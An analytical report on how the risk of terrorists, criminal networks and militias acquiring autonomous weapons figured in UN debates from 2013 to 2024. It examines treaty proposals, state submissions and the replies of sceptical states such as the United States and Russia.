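# Non-state actors in the UN debate on autonomous weapons: the argument for a treaty and the replies of opposing states

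## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the early concern about terrorist acquisition, 2013 to 2022

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses a working definition of an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States had not agreed on a definition by 2022. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and many of them want a treaty. Most of their reasons concern use by armies, which they fear would kill civilians unlawfully, leave nobody accountable and let machines choose whom to kill. Some supporters of a treaty also argue that if states build autonomous weapons, terrorists, criminal networks and militias will get them too.

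The definition covers some weapons already in use. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes an anti-tank artillery weapon that delegates heard about at that year's Geneva talks, when it had been in service for fifteen years. The crew chooses only an area. Two munitions then scan it with heat and radar sensors, each covering a circle 200 metres across, and strike if they detect a target; otherwise they destroy themselves. Nobody can call them off after release.

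The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches a video feed, chooses a target, such as a particular truck, and fires a missile at it. Mary Cummings of Duke University, who addressed the same talks, described the drone as a robotic executor between a human who decides and a human who validates the target. In an autonomous weapon, she said, a computer would do the validating. A quadcopter that flies by satellite navigation to coordinates someone has typed in, and drops a grenade there, steers itself but does not select the target. Neither kind of drone is an autonomous weapon, so a report that a militia flies drones does not by itself show that it has autonomous weapons.

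### The forum in Geneva

UN human rights investigators and campaigners warned about autonomous weapons before governments did. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces the debate back to 2010, when Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the General Assembly on "lethal robotic technology". Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty ban in 2012, and Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, urged national moratoriums in 2013. Blanchard and Goussac identify compliance with the law, accountability, transparency and testing as themes of these reports. Later in 2013, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to take up the subject.

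The CCW is a framework treaty of 1981 with 128 member states. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in separate protocols, which cover weapons such as mines, booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could take the form of a new protocol. The convention is based on two rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict: a ban on indiscriminate attacks and a ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Because of this basis, discussion tends to focus on how armies use a weapon rather than on who might acquire it. Blanchard and Goussac report that most states regard the security aspects of the subject as outside the remit of the Geneva talks.

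Members decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision or a mandate. The General Assembly, as the Carnegie Council points out, decides by majority, so supporters of new rules eventually turned to it. Austria led a joint statement by 70 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2022, and then Assembly resolution 78/241 in December 2023.

Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has conducted the Geneva talks. Any CCW member may take part, and other states may observe. The GGE also works by consensus. It can only make recommendations, and it is up to CCW members to act on them. The ICRC and non-governmental organisations, chiefly the coalition Stop Killer Robots (known in those years as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots), speak and submit papers but cannot make or block decisions.

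### Black markets and terrorists

An early and influential version of the argument about non-state actors came from outside the talks. On 28 July 2015, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers released the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a conference in Buenos Aires. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, and its signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher involved in the letter, told *Communications of the ACM* (2015) that its purpose was to "help move the UN talks along".

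The signatories argued that if one major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, others would follow and an arms race would be virtually inevitable. Because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or scarce raw materials, every significant military power would be able to mass-produce them cheaply, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories expected the weapons to "appear on the black market" sooner or later and reach terrorists, dictators who want to control their populations, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. They thought the weapons well suited to assassination and to killing members of a chosen ethnic group. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

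This warning takes up one paragraph of a short letter, and it is a forecast. The signatories cited no case of an armed group using such a weapon and no study of how comparable weapons had leaked from arsenals. They relied mostly on the comparison with the Kalashnikov. Their list also includes dictators, but a dictator normally commands a state and its army and has no need of a black market, so only part of the warning is about non-state actors. The signatories did not explain how a ban would keep the weapons from terrorists, but they implied that weapons no army mass-produces cannot leak from armies.

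In *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter on the day of its release. It presented the point about black markets and terrorists as the signatories' finding and added no evidence of its own.

By 2018, states had briefly put their concern about terrorists acquiring autonomous weapons on the official record. The main text of that year's United Nations report lists harm to civilians and combatants, arms races and a lower threshold for using force as risks that delegations raised. A second sentence adds proliferation, "acquisition and use by terrorists", hacking, and damage to confidence in civilian technology. The chair's summary, issued on his own responsibility, mentions "the danger of proliferation to non-State actors including terrorists". Neither passage names the delegations, so it is unclear from them whether the concern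 came from supporters of a treaty, opponents or both.

The same summary records that some delegations advocated transparency and confidence-building measures, such as sharing experience of national policies, to prevent an arms race or proliferation to terrorist groups. These measures fell far short of a treaty. Meanwhile, Austria, Brazil and Chile submitted a proposal to negotiate a binding instrument, but its title named "Legal, Humanitarian and Ethical Concerns" and did not mention security. At least on the face of these documents, states in 2018 had not yet firmly linked the fear of terrorist acquisition to the demand for a treaty.

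### The guiding principle of 2019

The GGE did, however, include this concern in a text that every participating state accepted. Its 2018 report contained ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019 the group dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on human–machine interaction. The CCW's annual meeting adopted all eleven that November. They appear in annex III of the United Nations' *Final report* (2019), document CCW/MSP/2019/9.

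Principle (f) is the one that concerns terrorists. As Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reproduce it in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a state that develops or buys a new weapon of this kind should consider physical security, other safeguards such as protection against hacking and faked data, "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups", and proliferation.

A state that has considered these risks need not reach any particular conclusion, report to anyone, or give up a weapon that terrorists might steal. Principle (e), on legal reviews of new weapons, is stricter. Under it, a determination "must be made", because states already have such obligations under international law. Principle (f) refers to no existing obligation and creates no new legal duty. According to the introduction to the principles, states affirmed them all "without prejudice to the result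 of future discussions", which left both sides free to keep arguing about a treaty.

The scope is also narrow because "terrorist groups" excludes criminal networks and any insurgents whom nobody calls terrorists. A separate phrase covers proliferation without specifying the recipients. Richard Moyes objected to the label itself in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). Article 36, a British non-profit organisation, was pressing states to move on to actual policy measures, so he was not defending autonomous weapons. He called the mention of terrorist groups "a retrograde step" in a CCW document because any party to a conflict, including a state, can commit crimes of terror. He also argued that the political vocabulary of terrorism had no place in a legal framework that applies to all parties. Finally, he observed that the paragraph could apply to any weapons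 system. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to build on principle (f), because a general duty of care over arsenals gives no special reason for a treaty on autonomy.

States adopted the principles by consensus, so the list of supporters is broad and rather uninformative. The 2018 GGE had already adopted the sentence about terrorist groups, word for word, in its consensus report. The participants included the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom, along with Austria, Brazil, Chile and Pakistan. The members of the CCW then endorsed the full set in November 2019, "after considerable debate", according to the Arms Control Association, at a meeting that could not agree to start work on a legal instrument. France and Germany went further. Through their diplomatic initiative, the Alliance for Multilateralism, they issued a declaration that urged states to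 promote the principles worldwide. It called for the production, use and transfer of future autonomous weapons to be "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control", which implies keeping them out of private hands but does not mention non-state actors. The ICRC (2019) welcomed the GGE's report and singled out the new principle on human–machine interaction.

By the end of 2019, both supporters and opponents of a treaty had accepted that the risk of terrorists acquiring autonomous weapons was worth considering, but they had not agreed on any of its implications.

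### Three claims in one argument

The 2015 signatories presented their argument as a single chain, but it contains three claims, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others. No party to the talks divides the argument this way; this report does so for analysis.

1. Access: armed groups will want autonomous weapons and will be able to obtain them.
2. Supply: production by states makes the weapons easier for armed groups to obtain.
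3. Remedy: binding international rules would reduce the spread.

Whether a non-state group acquires autonomous weapons depends on its motive as well as its means. A group with a cheap, remotely piloted drone may gain little by letting software choose the target. It may also gain a good deal, because a weapon that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the signal. Groups can steal, capture or buy finished weapons, or copy designs and software that a state paid to develop. They can also assemble weapons from commercial parts, in which case state production may matter much less.

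The signatories stressed that the weapons would be cheap and made from ordinary materials, which partly undercuts their own argument. If that is true, armed groups are more likely to get the weapons but less likely to get them from states. A treaty that halted military production would do little about a workshop that never depended on it. The argument is strongest if the weapons are too hard for most groups to build but easy enough to steal, buy or imitate once armies have them in quantity.

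Another difficulty with this remedy is that only states can join a treaty. International humanitarian law binds armed groups that are parties to a conflict, and the CCW applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states, but a group that already attacks civilians is unlikely to respect another rule. A treaty would have to affect such groups mostly through governments, by leading them to reduce their stocks, guard their stores better, limit transfers and make private possession a crime. Whether a given treaty would do this depends on its terms.

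### The two-tier approach and the 2021 Review Conference

By 2021 support was growing for a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. The second would regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets or the circumstances of their use. Bruun, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, found an emerging consensus on the prohibition, but not on the details. The two-tier approach raises a problem about non-state actors that the 2015 letter did not have to address. Armies would go on building and storing the permitted weapons, and thieves and smugglers could still obtain them unless the second tier covered security and transfers as well as use.

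Bruun's account of the 2021 talks contains nothing about acquisition by non-state actors. Delegations argued over definitions, human control, accountability, legal reviews, algorithmic bias and ethics. The ICRC called that year for new binding rules, joining a large group of states that included Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and the members of the African Union. Several military powers warned against premature regulation, the United States promoted a non-binding code of conduct, and Russia held that existing law was enough. India, Turkey and the United States wanted any political declaration to rest on past consensus, such as the guiding principles, while Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought that merely restating the principles was not enough.

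The CCW's Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, did not open negotiations. Russia had argued for simply renewing the GGE's old mandate. Members compromised by giving the group ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures", working again by consensus. Sixteen frustrated states, including Austria, Brazil and Germany, declared that states should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

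## The case for a treaty as put to the General Assembly, 2023 and 2024

On 22 December 2023 the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, adopted resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In it, states expressed concern about an emerging arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and "proliferation, including to non-State actors". The term "non-State actors" is wider than "terrorist groups", the term used in the 2019 guiding principles.

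The phrase is in the preamble, which sets out the Assembly's reasons and concerns but contains no requests or instructions. The Assembly's requests, recommendations and decisions are in the numbered operative paragraphs that follow, which carry more weight, though even they do not bind states as a treaty would. Diplomats can still quote the phrase as evidence that most governments have acknowledged a problem, and the drafters of the next resolution can start from its wording.

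None of the four operative paragraphs of resolution 78/241 deals with proliferation. The General Assembly used the first to stress the urgent need to address the challenges of autonomous weapons, the second and third to ask the Secretary-General to collect views, and the last to put the subject on the following year's agenda. States that wanted to raise armed groups could do so under the second, which covers views on "security" challenges, among others.

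The 152 votes are also weak evidence of agreement about armed groups or a treaty, because states voted on the text as a whole. Canada, for example, supported the resolution but wrote a few months later that it was unclear what gaps in existing law a new treaty would fill.

A year later, on 2 December 2024, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Its preamble extends the phrase to "proliferation, including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". The text does not explain the addition or name the state that proposed it. In the arms trade, an unauthorised recipient is normally someone whom the exporting state has not approved to hold the weapons. This could be another government, if the original buyer resells a shipment without permission. The new words therefore seem to cover diversion to other states as well as to armed groups.

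The operative part again has no measure against proliferation, but it provides for two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states, the ICRC and civil society. The Assembly asked participants to discuss aspects that the Geneva experts might not yet have covered in detail. It also called for an approach that included security perspectives, which allowed participants to raise the argument about armed groups.

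### The Secretary-General's survey of opinion

In July 2024 the United Nations published the views that the Assembly had requested in 2023, in the 179-page *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), document A/79/88. Secretary-General António Guterres summarised states' replies in the first part, added his conclusions, and reproduced the submissions in two annexes.

The summary mentions armed groups three times. Paragraph 42 records that states "expressed concern" about proliferation to non-state actors, "such as terrorist and criminal groups". Paragraph 83 lists what a treaty might contain beyond prohibitions and regulations, including "measures to prevent the proliferation and unauthorized use" of the weapons. Paragraph 85 lists risk mitigation measures, which are steps a state takes with its own weapons. One is to prevent unauthorised access, "including of non-State actors".

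A treaty could oblige every party to guard its stocks of autonomous weapons and let other parties check its reports. A risk mitigation measure can remain a national policy, so a government can adopt one to keep the weapons from armed groups and still reject a treaty. Russia, for example, opposed any new restrictions but proposed keeping the weapons out of the hands of non-state actors as a risk mitigation measure.

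Paragraph 42 does not give the number of states that shared the concern. By a rough count of the 43 individual submissions from member and observer states in the first annex, eleven governments that wanted new international rules also warned about armed, terrorist or criminal groups: Austria, Costa Rica, Fiji, Honduras, Moldova, New Zealand, Pakistan, the Philippines, Serbia, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka. Most devoted a sentence or two to the point. Cuba, Egypt and the State of Palestine argued for binding rules without mentioning such groups, and Mexico's own list of security risks includes asymmetric warfare, escalation and an arms race but not armed groups.

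Mexico did, however, endorse the chair's summary of a conference that Austria held in Vienna in April 2024, with more than 1,000 participants and delegations from 144 states. Austria warned in the summary that proliferation to "non-state armed groups and other violent actors" might worsen security both in armed conflict and in law enforcement. Twenty states, including Austria, had endorsed the summary by the time it went to Guterres. Austria issued it on its own responsibility, so the other participants had not agreed to it. More states therefore shared the concern than the count of eleven suggests, but for many of these states it was one item in a long text mostly about human control, accountability and ethics.

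### Smugglers, swarms and hackers

Costa Rica wrote the longest passage of any state on non-state actors and gave it a separate heading. It has no army, and it described a danger to police forces and the public more than to soldiers. It argued that criminal groups could use autonomous weapons to protect drug shipments, control territory, and attack police, emergency services and civilians. These uses are plausible. A gang with territory to hold might well want a weapon that attacks whatever enters an area and needs no operator on watch. But Costa Rica did not explain how gangs would get the weapons, beyond suggesting that the development of autonomous weapons could help criminals diversify their arsenals.

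The West African states came closer to an explanation in a communiqué that members of the Economic Community of West African States adopted in Freetown in April 2024, and that Sierra Leone submitted as their agreed position. They said poor international regulation of the arms trade had made armed conflict and terrorism worse in their region. They feared that autonomous weapons would become "increasingly easy to replicate and easily fungible", and that criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups would then acquire them through trade and transfer. They concluded that without specific international regulation, this spread would create new threats and undermine regional efforts to build peace.

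The communiqué makes a fuller argument than the 2015 open letter, because it draws on experience with other weapons and explains why the absence of rules matters. But its argument has the same weakness as the letter's, since trade rules will not stop a group that can copy the weapons itself. They would help more if the group still had to get the hard part, perhaps the targeting software or a reliable sensor, from a state or a company. The communiqué does not distinguish between these two cases. The West African experience also concerns conventional arms in general, and the communiqué cites no autonomous weapon that has reached an armed group.

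Pakistan argued that without meaningful restraints, some states would develop autonomous weapons and others would feel compelled to follow, and that the resulting arms race would increase the risk of proliferation to non-state actors. By this reasoning, a treaty would reduce the risk indirectly, by slowing the build-up of national arsenals. Pakistan did not say how the weapons would get from those arsenals to armed groups. Sri Lanka also listed access by non-state actors among the risks. It considered arms races likely, partly because states could acquire the technology fairly easily.

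New Zealand made the most definite forecast. It considered it "almost certain" that autonomous weapons would proliferate and that armed groups would obtain them "sooner or later", for use in war, terrorism or crime. In the same submission, it rejected a blanket ban, arguing that lawful autonomous weapons may have legitimate military benefits, and favoured the two-tier approach instead. It did not say whether this approach would prevent the spread to armed groups, delay it, or make no difference. Given its forecast, prevention seems unlikely to have been the main reason for its position.

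Serbia's list of dangers includes possession of autonomous weapons by violent non-state actors and, as a separate entry, swarms of single-use drones, which could kill large numbers of people whatever their size. "A single individual can carry out such an attack," it wrote, adding that defence would be difficult. Serbia did not say that this individual would be a terrorist, and a soldier could also launch a swarm. But the concern is especially relevant to small groups. When each drone needs its own pilot, the number of pilots limits the scale of an attack, and autonomy would remove that limit.

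Honduras wrote that armed groups were threatening to tamper with the technology underlying autonomous weapons in order to use them against states. A group could then turn a government's own weapon against it without physically acquiring the weapon. Costa Rica similarly feared that the specialised skills involved would encourage cybercrime groups to hack the weapons and change their targets. Neither country cited an incident. The obvious defence against hacking is secure software and communications, which governments already have their own reasons to want, so the fear of hacking supports a treaty less than the fear of theft or smuggling does. A treaty might still set a minimum standard for governments that would otherwise economise on security.

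Serbia and Moldova also mentioned cases of use. Serbia said it was a victim of attacks in 1999 with similar weapons "of only a slightly older generation". Moldova referred to the Libyan civil war, where forces used autonomous weapons against people in 2020, according to a report to the Security Council. It gave this as an example of growing military use and named proliferation to armed groups as a further risk. Neither country reported that an armed group had obtained an autonomous weapon from a state.

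Austria wanted the framework to include human rights law and international criminal law as well as international humanitarian law, because people were likely to use autonomous weapons outside armed conflict. International humanitarian law does not apply, for example, to a gang's attack on a police station in peacetime. Austria also cited the technology's civilian uses and private industry's large role in developing it. This would extend a treaty's scope beyond the battlefield, though national police and courts would still have to deal with such an attack.

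### Guterres and the campaigners

Guterres made a different case from these states. He called for a treaty in his 2023 policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*, and repeated the call on 5 October 2023 with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. He wanted states to conclude the treaty by 2026. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully, and regulate all others. These terms distinguish between weapons by how people control them and whether their use can be lawful, regardless of who holds them.

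His conclusions in the United Nations report, paragraphs 88 to 93, make the same argument. He described machines with the power to take human lives as "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", and called their targeting of people a moral line that must not be crossed. He wrote that human control was essential to responsibility, lawful conduct and ethical decisions. These paragraphs mention security in general terms but not non-state actors, although he had recorded states' concern about them earlier in the report. The omission does not show that he thought the danger unimportant, but his reasons for a treaty would hold even if armed groups never acquired an autonomous weapon.

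The same is true of several of the 28 civil society replies in the second annex. Amnesty International wrote mainly about police forces. It argued that a machine cannot calm a situation or judge whether force is still necessary, and that police databases could supply an autonomous weapon with a list of suspects. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy organisation, concentrated on nuclear war. It feared, for instance, that swarms of autonomous weapons might find a country's missile submarines and frighten that country into using its nuclear weapons. Its quotation of the Assembly's concern about proliferation ends just before the words about non-state actors. Africa Teen Geeks, an education charity, mentioned hacking and an arms race but not acquisition by armed groups.

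In February 2023, Latin American governments declared at a regional conference in Costa Rica that human control was needed to ensure "individual accountability and State responsibility". A month later, the leaders of 22 Ibero-American countries adopted a similar declaration that added the responsibility of "non-State armed groups". The addition concerns who should answer for unlawful attacks. It implies that armed groups might use autonomous weapons, but neither declaration mentions keeping the weapons from them.

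### What the proposed rules would do about armed groups

The ICRC based its case on legal, ethical and humanitarian concerns and, at least in the report's summary of its submission, did not use armed groups as an argument either. But it proposed one of the rules most relevant to them. Under its proposal, states could not develop, produce, stockpile or use two kinds of autonomous weapon, or transfer them "directly or indirectly to anyone". The first is weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict and limit. The second is weapons designed or used to be triggered by people, or to recognise people as targets. Kiribati endorsed both prohibitions in the ICRC's words.

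"Anyone" includes insurgents, criminals and private companies, and "indirectly" would cover delivery through a middleman. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has a nearly identical clause. The ban on stockpiles may matter even more than the ban on transfers, because nobody can steal weapons from an army that has none. The ICRC's proposal offers a reasonably clear way to reduce the number of these two kinds of weapon in the hands of armed groups, provided that the producing states join and comply.

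The route is much less clear for the weapons that would remain legal, such as one that attacks only tanks. In its summary, the ICRC proposed human supervision and limits on these weapons' targets, on where and for how long they operate, and on the number of attacks. Someone who stole such a weapon would not have to observe these limits. For weapons that a person cannot supervise and switch off, the ICRC wanted a mechanism that destroys or disables them once they have served their purpose. That might stop a group from reusing a weapon it finds on the battlefield, but it would help against weapons stolen before launch only if the group could not bypass the mechanism.

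Most of the other detailed proposals have the same gap. Pakistan would prohibit the transfer of autonomous weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with the law, but would restrict only how armies use other autonomous weapons. Sixteen states supported a draft protocol to the CCW that would prohibit the transfer of weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Fiji went further and asked for a treaty with regulations "to prevent the proliferation and unauthorized use of autonomous weapons", which is almost the wording of paragraph 83. Neither Fiji nor Guterres's summary specified the regulations.

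The Philippines named acquisition by armed non-state actors as one of the threats that a new protocol should address, and it wanted states to register, track and analyse autonomous weapons. A register could show that a weapon was missing and perhaps where it had come from. Outside the protocol, the Philippines also wanted members of export control regimes, in which supplier states coordinate limits on sales, to agree on a working definition of these weapons and on possible controls. These might cover software that autonomously identifies targets for offensive weapons.

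Software matters here because an autonomous weapon need not be a single object that customs officers can recognise. Article 36 wrote in its submission that such a system may consist of widely dispersed parts, each of which can also work non-autonomously, although it was discussing how to draft rules on human control, not smuggling. A ban on transferring finished weapons could therefore miss a shipment of ordinary drones and the software sent separately to make them autonomous.

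Argentina likewise asked states to update their export controls to prevent proliferation, and to include "intangible technologies" in them, which would cover software and technical knowledge. It did not mention armed groups. It also insisted that no measure should limit the right of states to acquire, produce or transfer autonomous technologies, including developments in artificial intelligence. Governments could perhaps satisfy both demands by licensing sales to other states and refusing private buyers they do not trust. But armed groups can obtain the software from more places as it circulates more freely among states and companies.

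## How states that oppose or doubt a treaty replied, 2023 and 2024

When Guterres asked governments for their views, most of those that opposed or doubted a treaty did not answer the warning about armed groups. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, count 73 states in his survey. Canada, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States took part but did not mention non-state actors. China, which was open to a legal ban on some autonomous weapons but rejected blanket restrictions, did not mention them either. Russia mentioned them at the end of a list. The sceptics wrote mostly about how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and why the Geneva talks should remain the main forum, so their arguments relate to terrorists and gangs only indirectly.

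### National safeguards

Russia came closest to accepting the danger from non-state actors. Its submission to the United Nations proposed nine ways to reduce the risks of autonomous weapons, such as realistic testing, training for operators, and a way to abort a mission. The fifth is "maximum protection against unauthorized access". The ninth is to stop the weapons "falling into the hands of non-State actors", who might use them illegally. Russia did not say how states should do this, and it suggested no standards for guarding depots or vetting buyers.

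Russia made clear that governments should act on their own. It saw "no convincing grounds" for new limits on autonomous weapons and considered even agreed "rules of conduct" premature. It would let each state decide the forms of human control, and it noted that states need not publish their legal reviews of new weapons. Under this arrangement, other governments could not check whether Russia had secured its weapons, and they would have no agreed standard to hold it to.

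The case for national measures is still reasonable, because only the state that owns a weapon can secure it, and it can start without waiting for consensus in Geneva. But thieves and smugglers can target the worst-guarded store in a region, so a careful government may still face weapons lost by a less careful neighbour. A treaty could set a common minimum standard, though few of the proposals states made in 2024 included one.

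India also supported unspecified measures to reduce risk, provided that any agreement on them respected "national jurisdictions and competence" and took account of each country's capacities. It called the guiding principles of 2019 a "foundational framework", and under one of these principles states should consider the risk that terrorist groups will acquire the weapons. India can therefore say that it has already accepted this concern, although the principle requires very little of India. It did not want parallel sets of rules outside the Geneva talks.

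### Export controls and paragraph 43

In paragraph 43 of his report, Guterres recorded another possible answer, "the view" that export control regimes could deal with the risk of proliferation. He also recorded a warning against "undue restrictions" on transfers of the technology, and attributed neither point to anyone. He often wrote "several States" elsewhere in the report, so the singular "view" probably means that few governments made the first point.

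The individual submissions suggest, but do not prove, which states these were. The Philippines is the closest match for the first view, because it asked members of the regimes to work out possible controls. Australia is another candidate because its submission has a heading on "Proliferation risks", but the heading alone does not show what Australia proposed. Argentina is the closest match for the warning. It insisted on the right of states to transfer autonomous technologies and feared rules that would reserve the benefits of new technology for the most advanced countries.

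The Philippines and Argentina both wanted a treaty. The Philippines proposed export controls in addition to a new protocol, and Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists Argentina among the supporters of a binding instrument. Paragraph 43 is therefore poor evidence that opponents offered export controls as a substitute for a treaty. Some sceptics shared Argentina's general worry: India did not want states to stigmatise technologies that could reduce poverty, and Russia did not want a definition of autonomous weapons to hold back peaceful robotics.

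The main regime for conventional arms is the Wassenaar Arrangement, to which both India and Russia belong. Its members agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each member writes the lists into its own law. A company must apply for a licence to export a listed item. Officials look at the item, the buyer and the stated purpose, and may demand an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will hold the goods and on what conditions. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

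The United States praised this kind of oversight on 1 November 2023 in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee (United Nations, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2023). Explaining her country's support for a new global framework on ammunition, the American delegate, Ms. Storsve, said that the exporting state should assess the risk, determine the permitted user and set restrictions. She also recommended monitoring after the sale to prevent diversion, but did not mention diversion when she turned to autonomous weapons. The ammunition framework is voluntary, as Iran stressed at the same meeting, so the United States could have suggested something similar for autonomous weapons without conceding the need for a treaty.

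Export controls would probably work best against finished military weapons and specialised parts, such as advanced targeting sensors. They are much weaker against a group that buys hobby drones and ordinary processors. Sweden said in its submission that civilian and military technology overlap considerably, and that commercial interests often drive development. Governments can hardly require a licence for every small motor or camera. The Wassenaar lists also exempt software already in the public domain, so a group could legally download a program that recognises vehicles and adapt it. China, the largest maker of civilian drones, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Export licences apply to sales across borders, so they do not prevent theft from a depot or capture in battle.

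The United States argued in its full 2024 submission that states should define autonomous weapons by how people use them, because technical criteria may soon become obsolete. That may be sensible for the law on using weapons, but export officials need technical criteria because they have to decide whether a particular chip or program is on the export control list before anyone has used it.

### Is the danger overstated?

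Russia's complaint that supporters of a treaty exaggerated the risks also comes from the meeting of 1 November 2023, shortly before the committee voted on the draft of resolution 78/241. The Russian delegate, Mr. Belousov, called the text "one-sidedly and unjustifiably focused" on the risks and challenges of autonomous weapons. He said that presentations to the Geneva experts had shown the weapons' value in defence, in dealing with mines and in "combating terrorist threats". He spoke of terrorists as possible targets of a state's autonomous weapons and did not discuss whether they might acquire such weapons.

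Belousov disputed the balance of the whole draft and does not seem to have objected to the words about non-state actors in particular. He announced that Russia would vote against the resolution and, in separate votes, against two paragraphs of the preamble and two operative paragraphs. The two in the preamble can be identified from Iran's explanation of its own abstention. One concerned human rights, and the other welcomed conferences, at least one of which Iran said had deliberately excluded some states. Neither is the paragraph on proliferation. Iran also complained that the draft did not define its subject, but it too raised no objection about armed groups.

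The United States voted for the resolution and made a more developed argument the following year. In the security section of its full submission, it acknowledged that some people saw "risks of proliferation, destabilization, or unintended escalation". It said it was premature to conclude that autonomous weapons would have such effects, since responsible states had deployed them for many years without them. It argued that prudent use could even reduce the danger of war. For example, a weapon that shoots down an incoming attack gives leaders time to think before they retaliate, and losing an uncrewed vehicle puts less pressure on them to respond than losing a crew. The United States had therefore "not been persuaded" that security concerns called for new arms control measures.

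The United States gave the most direct reply of any of these governments to the argument about proliferation, but the reply is incomplete. It listed proliferation first among the alleged risks, yet both of its examples concern escalation between states. The historical record it relied on is also of limited relevance. Its main examples of autonomous weapons in long service are Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot, which defend ships and territory against missiles and aircraft. These systems are large, expensive and hard to operate without trained crews, so the fact that armed groups have not acquired a Patriot battery is little reassurance about a small drone that can pick out a vehicle by itself. The advice to be prudent does not address theft, because a government cannot expect people who steal its weapons to follow it.

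The American argument is fairer as a criticism of the evidence offered by the treaty's supporters. In their 2024 submissions, they forecast that armed groups would obtain autonomous weapons but documented no case of a group getting one from a state. A government could reasonably ask for more than a forecast before giving up weapons it values. But waiting for the first case carries a risk, because the designs might already have spread by then.

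### Existing law and military benefit

The United States relied more on two other arguments. It held that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that these weapons can help armies obey it. Software that combines data from several sensors may identify a target more accurately than a soldier can, and a commander with better information can wait longer before ordering a strike. The United States feared that new bans would hold back such "smart" weapons and leave armies with "dumb" ones that are more dangerous to civilians.

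The United States proposed draft articles to the Geneva experts in 2023 with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. These also follow the two-tier approach but rest on existing law. As the United States summarised them, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to make attacks for which no commander would be responsible. For other autonomous weapons, the articles set out how commanders should distinguish military targets, weigh civilian harm and take precautions. States should also provide clear controls, guidance, training and rules of engagement.

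The summary contains nothing on transfers, theft or the security of stockpiles. Its ban on designing weapons "to spread terror among the civilian population" concerns a weapon's purpose, regardless of who holds it. The United States came closer to the subject when it described its separate Political Declaration on military uses of AI, launched in February 2023 and endorsed by more than 50 states by May 2024. It said the declaration's measures, which include rigorous testing and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, would help reduce "malicious exploitation" of military AI. An owner who could still reach a stolen weapon by radio might be able to disable it this way. But the declaration is not binding, and the United States did not say who it thought might exploit military AI.

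Israel also considered existing humanitarian law sufficient for any future use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict, and it denied that this law requires human control. It wrote this in May 2024, while it was at war with Hamas, an armed group, but it did not discuss whether such groups might acquire autonomous weapons. Nor did it mention transfers or stockpiles. The United Kingdom likewise saw no gap in the law, as it wrote in *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*.

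These governments may be right about the law on the use of weapons without answering the argument about supply. Humanitarian law forbids commanders to attack civilians, but it regulates much less closely how an army guards its depots, and it does not apply to a drug gang in a country at peace. The sceptics could reply that such matters belong in another forum because the Geneva talks deal with the conduct of war. That would be a reason to negotiate about armed groups elsewhere, but none of these governments proposed this in its submission.

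### Would a treaty affect terrorists?

None of the nine sceptical or undecided governments named at the start of this section objected in its 2024 submission that a treaty would bind states while terrorists ignored it. The nearest American argument concerned other states. Breaking Defense (2023) summed up a State Department statement as a fear that a treaty would hobble useful military technology in "those countries that actually comply". The United Kingdom was also worried about rival armies, and wanted all countries likely to develop the weapons to help negotiate any rules and to have the rules apply to them.

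The objection is correct but incomplete, because a treaty can still affect such groups by having governments keep smaller stocks, store them more safely, limit transfers and criminalize private possession. Criminal penalties could help even against people who intend to commit murder, because police could arrest them or their dealer before an attack. Moldova asked for similar measures, in the form of national and international mechanisms to hold people legally accountable for developing the weapons illegally.

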